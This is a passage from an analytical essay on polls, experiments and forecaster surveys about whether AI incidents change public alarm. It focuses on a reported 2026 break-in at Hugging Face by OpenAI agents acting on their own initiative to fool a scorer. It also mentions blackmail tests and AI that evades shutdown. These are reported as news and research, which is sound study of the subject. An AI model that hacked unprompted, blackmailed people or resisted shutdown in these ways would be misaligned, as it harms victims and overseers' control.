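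Misuse's lead in the polls doesn't disprove the theory that misalignment causes more alarm, relative to the damage, than any other source of harm. The theory is about how much one event adds to people's fear, while the poll measured how afraid people already were. Testing the theory takes experiments that show people an event and measure how their fear changes.

### What a forced choice can show

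A forced choice shows which of two worries is stronger in each person, but not how strong either one is. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since only 33 per cent picked autonomous agents, at least 40 per cent of the sample were concerned about human survival but did not pick them. Some of these people may fear both dangers and think misuse is more immediate. The survival question left the cause open, so others may have expected a person to be behind the threat. The 33 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many Americans are afraid of autonomous AI.

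Poll results look different when people can rate each issue separately. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Separate ratings have the opposite weakness, because respondents can call everything important.

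The two options in the Quinnipiac University Poll also differed in breadth. Humans using AI to do harm could mean a scammer, a terrorist, a dictator or a reckless company, whereas autonomous agents are one fairly specific danger. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in chose their target, which suggests the second option, but someone who mainly blames OpenAI for switching off safeguards could reasonably pick the first. Accidents and bias fit neither option well, so the poll gives only a rough comparison of two of the four sources of harm.

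### Misuse leads the longer lists too

Surveys with more options mostly show that people fear misuse. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people to rate 71 statements about AI. They rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest, at 68 per cent against an average of 35. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey about eight specific concerns, people worried most about faked photos and audio that could manipulate an election, with almost 40 per cent extremely concerned. AI-generated calls and messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second, and robots that provide health care were near the bottom.

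The most detailed ranking comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychology studies and reasoning tools. For *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 to 4. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which all involve people using AI against other people. Job losses came fourth. Bias and discrimination came tenth, which fits the comparison with radon, and superintelligence came thirteenth, one place below people secretly using AI to write their school assignments. The order in the middle of the list is not very reliable because the margins of error overlap, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve.

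People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation was .48, and a single underlying factor, general concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in responses. The source of harm can still matter, since nearly everyone could be a little more worried about scams than about superintelligence, whatever their general level of concern.

Listing options can influence people's answers, so it helps to compare these rankings with answers to an open question. For *Focus Poll* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults to say aloud how they felt about AI, then sorted the recordings by theme. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Misinformation partly falls under misuse, but the other two do not fit any of the four sources of harm. For example, a company that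 replaces its staff with AI is using a system that works as intended. A list of what went wrong in particular incidents leaves out this kind of harm, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective can include it, since it looks at incentives and competition.

Experts, like the public, put misuse first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists from around the world each picked the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the period to 2030. Their answers were widely spread. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 27 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 24 per cent and disinformation with 22 per cent.

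### People doubt catastrophe more than they underrate it

People worry most about misuse partly because they find it easier to believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, the last of which asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 how believable and, separately, how severe they found different AI harms. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and they thought catastrophe was less likely within ten years. But they rated the impact of catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of present harms.

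People gave the end of humanity and biased software similar scores for impact, which is odd. Perhaps they did not take the scale literally, or found it hard to picture an event they did not believe in. The result suggests that, to act as a warning shot, an incident would have to give people a reason to think extinction could happen, since most already know it would be bad. People already believe criminal misuse could happen. It was the second most expected of the 71 statements in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, just behind self-driving cars.

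Familiarity affected judgements of likelihood in one survey. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, many adapted from databases of AI incidents. In August 2025 they randomly assigned 960 Americans to one scenario each. Half read only how somebody was using the chatbot and had to imagine what could go wrong, while the other half also read what did go wrong. About 20 people read each version, enough to reveal large differences but not small ones.

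Participants generally thought failures in how people use AI were more likely than failures of the technology. Everyone who read about students getting the chatbot to write their essays thought this was very likely to happen in real life. Only one person who read about a chatbot answering a request for a summary with gibberish thought that was very likely. Participants also tended to rate physical injuries as less likely than other harms.

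When they had to imagine a failure for themselves, however, they seldom mentioned malicious use. They mostly thought of poor answers (28 per cent of responses) and made-up information (27 per cent). These results may differ from the polls because most of the scenarios asked people to imagine that they were using the chatbot, and few people picture themselves as the criminal. People may well expect the AI they use to make mistakes while also expecting strangers to commit crimes with AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the framing of the scenarios may have affected the answers.

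Two of the scenarios come close to separating cause from damage, because both involve a failure of common sense. In one, the chatbot tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K. In the other, it suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. People worried about false beliefs and loss of trust in the trivia scenario, and about bodily injury in the dinner scenario. Within a given scenario, people tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read what went wrong, so the setting seems to have mattered more than the technical failure.

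That is a reason to doubt that the public sorts incidents the way engineers do. It is weaker evidence about alarm, because Li and colleagues asked how likely each harm was, not how much it worried people. The scenarios also differed in both severity and cause, and 93 per cent of the participants already used generative AI. Asked in general who should deal with its harms, 49 per cent named governments or regulators, 47 per cent named AI companies and only 12 per cent named users, even though several scenarios described things users had done wrong.

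### Jobs and children before extinction

A person can worry about something without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each participant saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, which prevented them from rating everything highly.

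Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Even 18- to 24-year-olds, who were more receptive to messages about existential risk than most groups, ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues' test can't support their conclusion that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public. It ranks messages against one another without a comparison group that read nothing, so the last theme might still persuade many people and the first might persuade few. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. A single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to influence AI policy, and the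 paper argues for campaigns about everyday harms, so a result that supports this strategy so neatly warrants a little caution.

The comparison between weapons and existential risk is more useful here because both themes involve enormous harm, but a weapon usually has a human user. Weapons scored higher, which fits the other polls, in which people fear human users more than autonomous systems. But weapons are also more familiar, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that global tensions at the time raised the score for weapons.

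Children made a large difference to how people saw companion chatbots. In the same month, Travis M. found that relationships with AI came fifteenth out of 16 concerns, even though the definition mentioned emotional manipulation and unhealthy dependence. Half of the participants read a longer description, which was about adults in love with their chatbots. In focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, people kept bringing up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and children, the best-known victims of much the same technology, were near the top of that study's ranking. The two studies asked different questions, so their rankings are only roughly comparable.

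Concern about jobs may be less useful politically than its top ranking suggests. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely thought of raising it with politicians. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Online searches give a rough idea of what makes people think about regulation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when stories about chatbots and suicide filled the news. Searches reflect curiosity rather than concern, and the researchers warn that search volumes are volatile.

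### Does reading about a danger change people's minds?

Polls record the worries people already have, so they are a poor guide to how a new incident would change them. Experiments come closer by giving some people a text and comparing them with people who did not read it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

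A few catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they did not measure how long the effect lasted.

The experiments were mainly designed to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. On the whole, the catastrophe headlines did not reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The only result supporting the complaint came from the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment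 found no such fall.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that catastrophe stories do not distract individual readers, though it is a little less clear than the paper's title suggests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, points out that the stories could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot show whether they do.

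Describing an AI concern in more detail seems to have little effect on how worried people are. Travis M. gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each concern and gave another 203 a longer description with examples. Some of the examples were real, such as criminals who cloned a child's voice to ask a parent for money. The second group's concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-step scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of this size can miss a small effect, and many of the examples were probably familiar already. The result suggests that describing another well-known scam will not frighten many people.

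Some of the experts who objected to the word "rogue" thought it misled people about the Hugging Face break-in. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version of this worry, that human-like language affects how people see AI, on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or about the recommendation systems used by shops and streaming services. One version of the text used human-like language, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

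Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The texts were calm explanations of how AI works, so the study did not test how people react to headlines saying that an AI system has gone rogue.

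The other 97 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI and came away with a much worse opinion of its effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. Participants also had less confidence in safety testing, although the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain part of that change. The result was inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about humans losing control of AI. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The articles may also have frightened people about AI in general without convincing them that it could escape human control.

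### Company leaders' warnings and the Hugging Face story

The most direct evidence about a misalignment incident comes from focus groups. Engagious, an American research firm, used dial tests to find out which messages about AI risk would work with both conservatives and liberals. In these tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

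The script for the first round of dial tests argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

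It makes sense that a real event would persuade people more than a warning from Altman, because people have to trust the person giving a warning to be persuaded by it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The break-in also addresses the doubt that Hoes and Gilardi measured, about whether such things can happen at all. The talk of a warning shot needs qualifying, though. The break-in alarmed most participants as soon as they learned of it, but they had not known about it three or four weeks after OpenAI's announcement made headlines in several countries.

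However, this evidence is much weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers cannot check the size of the effect. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and the August participants may have differed from the July ones. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed their own incidents between the rounds, although people who had missed the Hugging Face story had probably missed those too.

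The scripts also changed in other ways. In the first round, the claim that AI is making people dumber had been ineffective because users did not think it applied to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The second script also admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Some of the improvement may have come from this admission, because acknowledging that a claim sounds far-fetched can make a sceptical listener more patient with it.

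Engagious was also looking for a persuasive story, which gave it a reason to report that it had found one. It never tried a different incident in the same place in the script, and a dramatic case of misuse, such as the theft of Mexican government data, might have persuaded people just as well. The groups therefore suggest that a real event is more convincing than a worried executive, but they do not show that the event had to be a case of misalignment. The future dangers in the script included AI acting alone and people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others. Engagious does not say which of these became more believable.

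Participants in the first round backed all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since support is already so high, an alarming incident has more room to change how much people care about such rules than whether they approve of them.

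### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies changes only the source of harm, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does. The closest are the studies by Bigman and colleagues, in which the same discrimination came from either a person or an algorithm, but they measured outrage at the act, not fear of what might follow. Comparing real incidents cannot isolate the effect of the source either, because the Hugging Face break-in and the espionage campaign differed in their victims, their timing and the conduct of the company, as well as in their cause.

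The experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would all read a news report about the same invented event, such as a break-in to a hospital's computers that exposes patients' records and delays 40 operations. In one version, a criminal tells an AI system to do it. In another, an AI agent does it unprompted while working on an ordinary task for a customer. In a third, an AI maintenance tool malfunctions, and in a fourth, a criminal breaks in without any AI. These versions separate two of the factors that *The AI risk repository* (2024) uses to classify the causes of AI risks: whether a human or an AI system acts, and whether the harm is intended. The hospital, the number of patients and the AI company's behaviour would have to be the same in every version.

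Half of the participants should read that staff stopped the problem before it delayed any operations. Researchers could then compare the effect of the cause with the effect of the damage, and learn how people react to a near miss. They would need several settings besides a hospital, since Li and colleagues found that worries depend heavily on the setting. Bias is the hardest source to include. A biased system could delay the same 40 operations by pushing immigrants to the back of the queue, but the harm would then fall on one group, which is part of what makes it bias.

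Researchers should ask participants separately how worried they are that the same thing will happen again and how worried they are about far larger harm from AI. Only the second answer shows whether the event worked as a warning shot. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the worry lasted. A control group that read no story would show how much worry each version of the story added.

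Such a study would be large but affordable. Suppose the source of harm has a small effect on worry, a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or roughly 400 people per version. Four causes and two levels of damage make eight versions, so with a control group the study would need about 3,600 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment alone.

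If the unprompted agent made participants worry more about larger harms than the criminal did, that would be good evidence for the theory about misalignment. If the two versions had the same effect, the different reactions to real incidents would probably come from something else, such as the company's behavior or the amount of coverage of the story. Researchers would also have to ask participants who they thought was behind the break-in, because many people may assume that somebody told the agent to do it, just as many experts suspected a foreign government in the first days after the attack on Hugging Face.

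## Whether incidents change minds: opinion trends and forecasters' updates

Americans worry more about AI than they did in 2021, but most of the increase came by 2023, before the blackmail tests, the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and the break-in at Hugging Face. If those incidents changed many minds, answers to the same poll question should differ before and after them. But Our World in Data notes that most surveys capture a single moment, and that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

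### The same questions, asked again

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It tracks the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The jump came as millions of people started using ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Sydney's threats also came during this period, but they were a small part of what people were hearing about AI.

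Pew's latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show any effect of the break-in. In the year before the survey, Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50 to 52 per cent over that year, too small a change to attribute to anything.

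Total concern held steady, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. It is hard to think of an incident that would raise concern in one group and lower it in the other. Worry about jobs explains part of the pattern, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. But people aged 50 to 64 also became more pessimistic about jobs while their overall concern was falling.

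Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent. Annual readings are too far apart to tie the rise to one incident. It may also reflect expectations about jobs, since the share expecting AI to cut jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent in the same year.

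The poll question most relevant to warning shots is YouGov's, which asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned on 3 April 2023, seven weeks after Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent on 27–30 June 2025.

That last rise is the best-timed evidence that the blackmail tests, which Anthropic published in May and June, affected opinion, but it isn't strong evidence. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll was of similar size, a change would have to exceed roughly √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, to be distinguishable from chance, and the rise was six points. People also seem to have been growing more negative about AI in general. Other worries grew by about as much over the same three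 months, including the worry that AI will reduce face-to-face contact, which has nothing to do with blackmail, and the share who expected AI to be bad for society had already climbed from 34 to 40 per cent between December 2024 and March 2025, before the tests were published.

In March 2026 YouGov found that 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but this is not comparable with the earlier 43 per cent, which was for a question about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a later reading on AI itself. Concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

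Party politics may affect people's views of AI more than any incident does. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of people who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. No incident in those months gave Republicans a reason to trust AI more, but a new president who opposed slowing its development may have.

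The Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so comparing answers from before and after that date would come close to a natural experiment, provided that similar people answered in both periods. The university's summary gives only combined results. Half of the adults were worried about AI and 30 per cent were angry, up from 19 per cent in late 2024.

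Of these series, only the Quinnipiac University Poll has readings from both well before and well after the break-in. In results published on 30 September 2026, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from the results of 30 March. So the summer's rogue agents and resignations had no visible effect on the answers. But the question was about daily life, and someone who became frightened of rogue agents in July might still expect AI to be useful for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

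### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed.

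Within days, the polling firm Public First ran an online poll for Politico. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, says the poll ran from 13 to 15 September. About 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were almost certain of it. The partisan gap was modest, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate chance. Of all respondents, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems.

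CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults interviewed by the Associated Press and NORC from 24 to 28 September agreed that AI is developing too fast. Among Democrats, 76 per cent agreed, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

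Some of the apparent surge in worry that AI could end humanity may be real, but these polls can't show how much, because each question takes less worry to say yes to than the one before. YouGov asked in June 2025 about concern that AI *will cause* the end of the human race (43 per cent). Politico asked in mid-September 2026 about the chance that it *could* destroy humanity (63 per cent), and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked two weeks later about concern that future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival (73 per cent).

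Even a matching poll from June 2026 would not have isolated the effect of the break-in, because too much else was happening. The Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, which ran as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), mentions fears about jobs, fights over data centres in the midterm campaigns and company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the story, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*. If a pollster asked him whether AI is moving too fast, his answer would not show how much each concern contributed to it.

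### Did insiders' warnings matter more than the break-in?

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation got more attention than the break-in. Politico and CBS both published polls on whether AI would harm or destroy humanity in the week after the resignation, about eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. News organisations pay for polls on what their audiences are talking about, so when they publish them is a rough measure of attention. Senator Hawley also opened his investigation of OpenAI in the week of the resignation, though he could have opened it as early as July.

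This fits Kasperson and colleagues' point that resignations on grounds of conscience can alarm people even though nobody is hurt. A resignation involves a named person and is easy to understand, whereas to follow the Hugging Face story, people had to learn what a sandbox is and why software would attack a company to fool a scoring program. Somebody who gives up a well-paid job is also harder to accuse of advertising than a chief executive, although only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

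People can pay attention to a warning without being persuaded by it, however. Engagious found that company leaders' warnings did little to persuade conservatives in its focus groups, and that the break-in was much more persuasive once people heard about it. Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", but there was no earlier poll to compare it with, and many Americans were worried about extinction long before September. The warnings may mostly have reminded people of something they already half believed.

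The effects of the break-in and Coxon's resignation are also hard to separate because the resignation came second. If Coxon had resigned a year earlier, journalists and senators would have had no rogue agents to mention alongside the resignation. Most likely, the break-in made the warnings more credible and more people heard about the break-in because of the warnings, but no poll taken so far can test this.

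### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, most of those who thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI did not name AI as one of their two top issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of voters thought such extinction was likely, while only 6 per cent named AI as a top issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

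These figures imply that voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, about one in 13 put AI in their top two priorities (2 points out of 27), compared with about one in 18 of everyone else (4 points out of 73). Rounding alone could account for a gap that small.

It is probably unfair to say they don't care. Some may call extinction likely in a poll without having thought about it much, and others may think voting wouldn't help. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters who do care also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job.

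Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. On this view, much of the public's concern will stay latent until an event activates it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the event would have to be a crisis.

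The comparison is imperfect because the break-in at Hugging Face changed nothing in most voters' lives. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* changed what millions of women could legally do, and everybody knew which politicians and judges were responsible. The break-in happened five weeks after the poll ended, so repeating the poll would show whether such an incident can raise salience as well as concern.

### What sceptical forecasters said would change their minds

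Forecasters did not expect voters to make AI a priority either. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to estimate the chance that at least 15 per cent of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem at the start of 2030. Half of them were very worried about AI and half were not, but the median answer in both groups was 5 per cent.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out what would change people's minds about AI. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential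 catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Argument had changed almost nobody's mind, so the researchers also asked what events would. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent after a single disaster in which an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. For two disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage, they said 0.32 per cent, or 1.3 per cent when they spent an hour on the question instead of ten minutes. People who write about warning shots often mistakenly cite the 0.25 per cent figure as the answer for a series of escalating disasters.

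### What the answers imply

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how strong the sceptics thought this evidence would be. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of catastrophe after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the event is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. For the single disaster:

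(0.0025 ÷ 0.9975) ÷ (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 2.5

The sceptics gave such a disaster a 3 per cent chance of happening by 2030. Their answers imply a chance of about 7.5 per cent if AI goes on to cause a catastrophe, and about 3 per cent if it doesn't. So even if AI was going to cause a catastrophe, they thought there would probably be no warning of that size by 2030. This view is coherent, because the catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after that.

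Treating the group's median answers as if they belonged to one person, the same calculation gives these results for several events, starting each time from 0.10 per cent:

| Event by 2030 | Time spent on the forecast | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Two escalating AI disasters | 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 3.2 |
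| Two escalating AI disasters | 1 hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 13 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 1% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| AI sways an election on its own initiative | 10 minutes | 0.3% | 1% | 10 |

The sceptics answered two questions twice, and on both they gave a figure about four times as high after an hour's thought. They never spent an hour on the question about a single disaster, so their famous estimate of 0.25 per cent may be several times lower than the one they would give after more thought.

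The sceptics' updates in the table also seem to have depended on the source of harm. In ten-minute forecasts, an evaluators' report with no victims changed the sceptics' forecasts as much as a disaster that killed 10,000 people, and an AI that interfered in an election unprompted changed them more. The escalating disasters could include misuse, such as a terrorist building a weapon with AI's help. These forecasters doubted that AI systems would seek power, so they updated most on events that would contradict that view. These updates measure what Slovic and colleagues call signal value, though with 11 people in the group, any one figure could easily have been different.

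Open-minded sceptics may still raise their estimates only slightly, because a forecaster's possible future estimates have to average out to the present one, weighted by how likely each is. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 0.10 per cent and gives a disaster a 3 per cent chance, their estimate after the disaster cannot exceed 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or 3.3 per cent, without contradicting those numbers. For the escalating disasters the ceiling is 40 per cent, so the sceptics' much lower answer of 1.3 per cent reflects doubt that even mass deaths would lead to extinction. Many of them thought that killing every human being would be very hard.

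By the same measure, the concerned group would learn less than the sceptics from the single disaster. Their estimate would rise from 25 to 32 per cent, which is a larger rise in percentage points than the sceptics' but implies a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. They gave the disaster a 17 per cent chance, so it would surprise them less.

Kokotajlo suggested that smaller events could add up. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2.5, it would take eight independent events to raise a sceptic's probability from 0.10 per cent to above 50 per cent. But the events may not be independent. After OpenAI's announcement, other companies found break-ins in their own records, and if several of these resulted from similar mistakes in setting up tests, the later ones provided much less evidence than the first.

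### Why a forecast is not a measure of alarm

Given ten minutes, the concerned group said that two of the escalating disasters would raise the risk to 37 per cent. After an hour's thought they said 17 per cent, below the 28 per cent at which those participants had started. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into action that makes a later catastrophe less likely, which is what a warning shot in the EA Forum's strict sense is supposed to do. A forecaster who expects a strong reaction can therefore be horrified by the event and still lower the estimate.

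People are also bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. The sceptics might likewise react more strongly to a real disaster than they predicted when they read a description of one.

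One of the questions comes fairly close to the Hugging Face break-in. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost them at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5 per cent chance by 2030 and said that if it happened, their estimate would double to 0.20 per cent. OpenAI's agents did hack on their own initiative, but it is debatable whether pausing some training counts as trying to disable them.

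Insiders' warnings would probably sway these sceptics even less, though a resignation from Anthropic may impress senators. The sceptics' estimate would not change if most of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own, but it would rise to 1 per cent if the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants assumed that people who reason as they do would change their minds only for good reasons, and were not planning simply to follow the crowd.

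All these answers date from spring 2023, three years before the break-in, so they show what the sceptics expected to think, not how they reacted to it. Rapid progress in AI since then need not have alarmed them either, because in 2023 both groups already thought powerful AI was about 90 per cent likely to arrive by 2100, and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100.

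None of the disasters in the table would clearly count as a warning shot by Kokotajlo's standard, which requires an event to change the minds of more than half the sceptics. One sceptic offered a less demanding standard, and thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance, since both are far too high. Someone who reasons like that could go from 0.10 to 1.3 per cent and support the same laws as the concerned group, while still disagreeing with nearly everyone in it about the odds.

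## Which incidents are recorded and which must be reported

The disasters that forecasters were asked to imagine have not happened, so researchers must learn from smaller events recorded in public databases, which rely mostly on the press. A few new laws require AI companies to report the worst incidents to the authorities. Most of the legal definitions depend on how much harm was done, so an event that revealed a lot but did little harm can go unreported.

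### One database run by editors, one by language models

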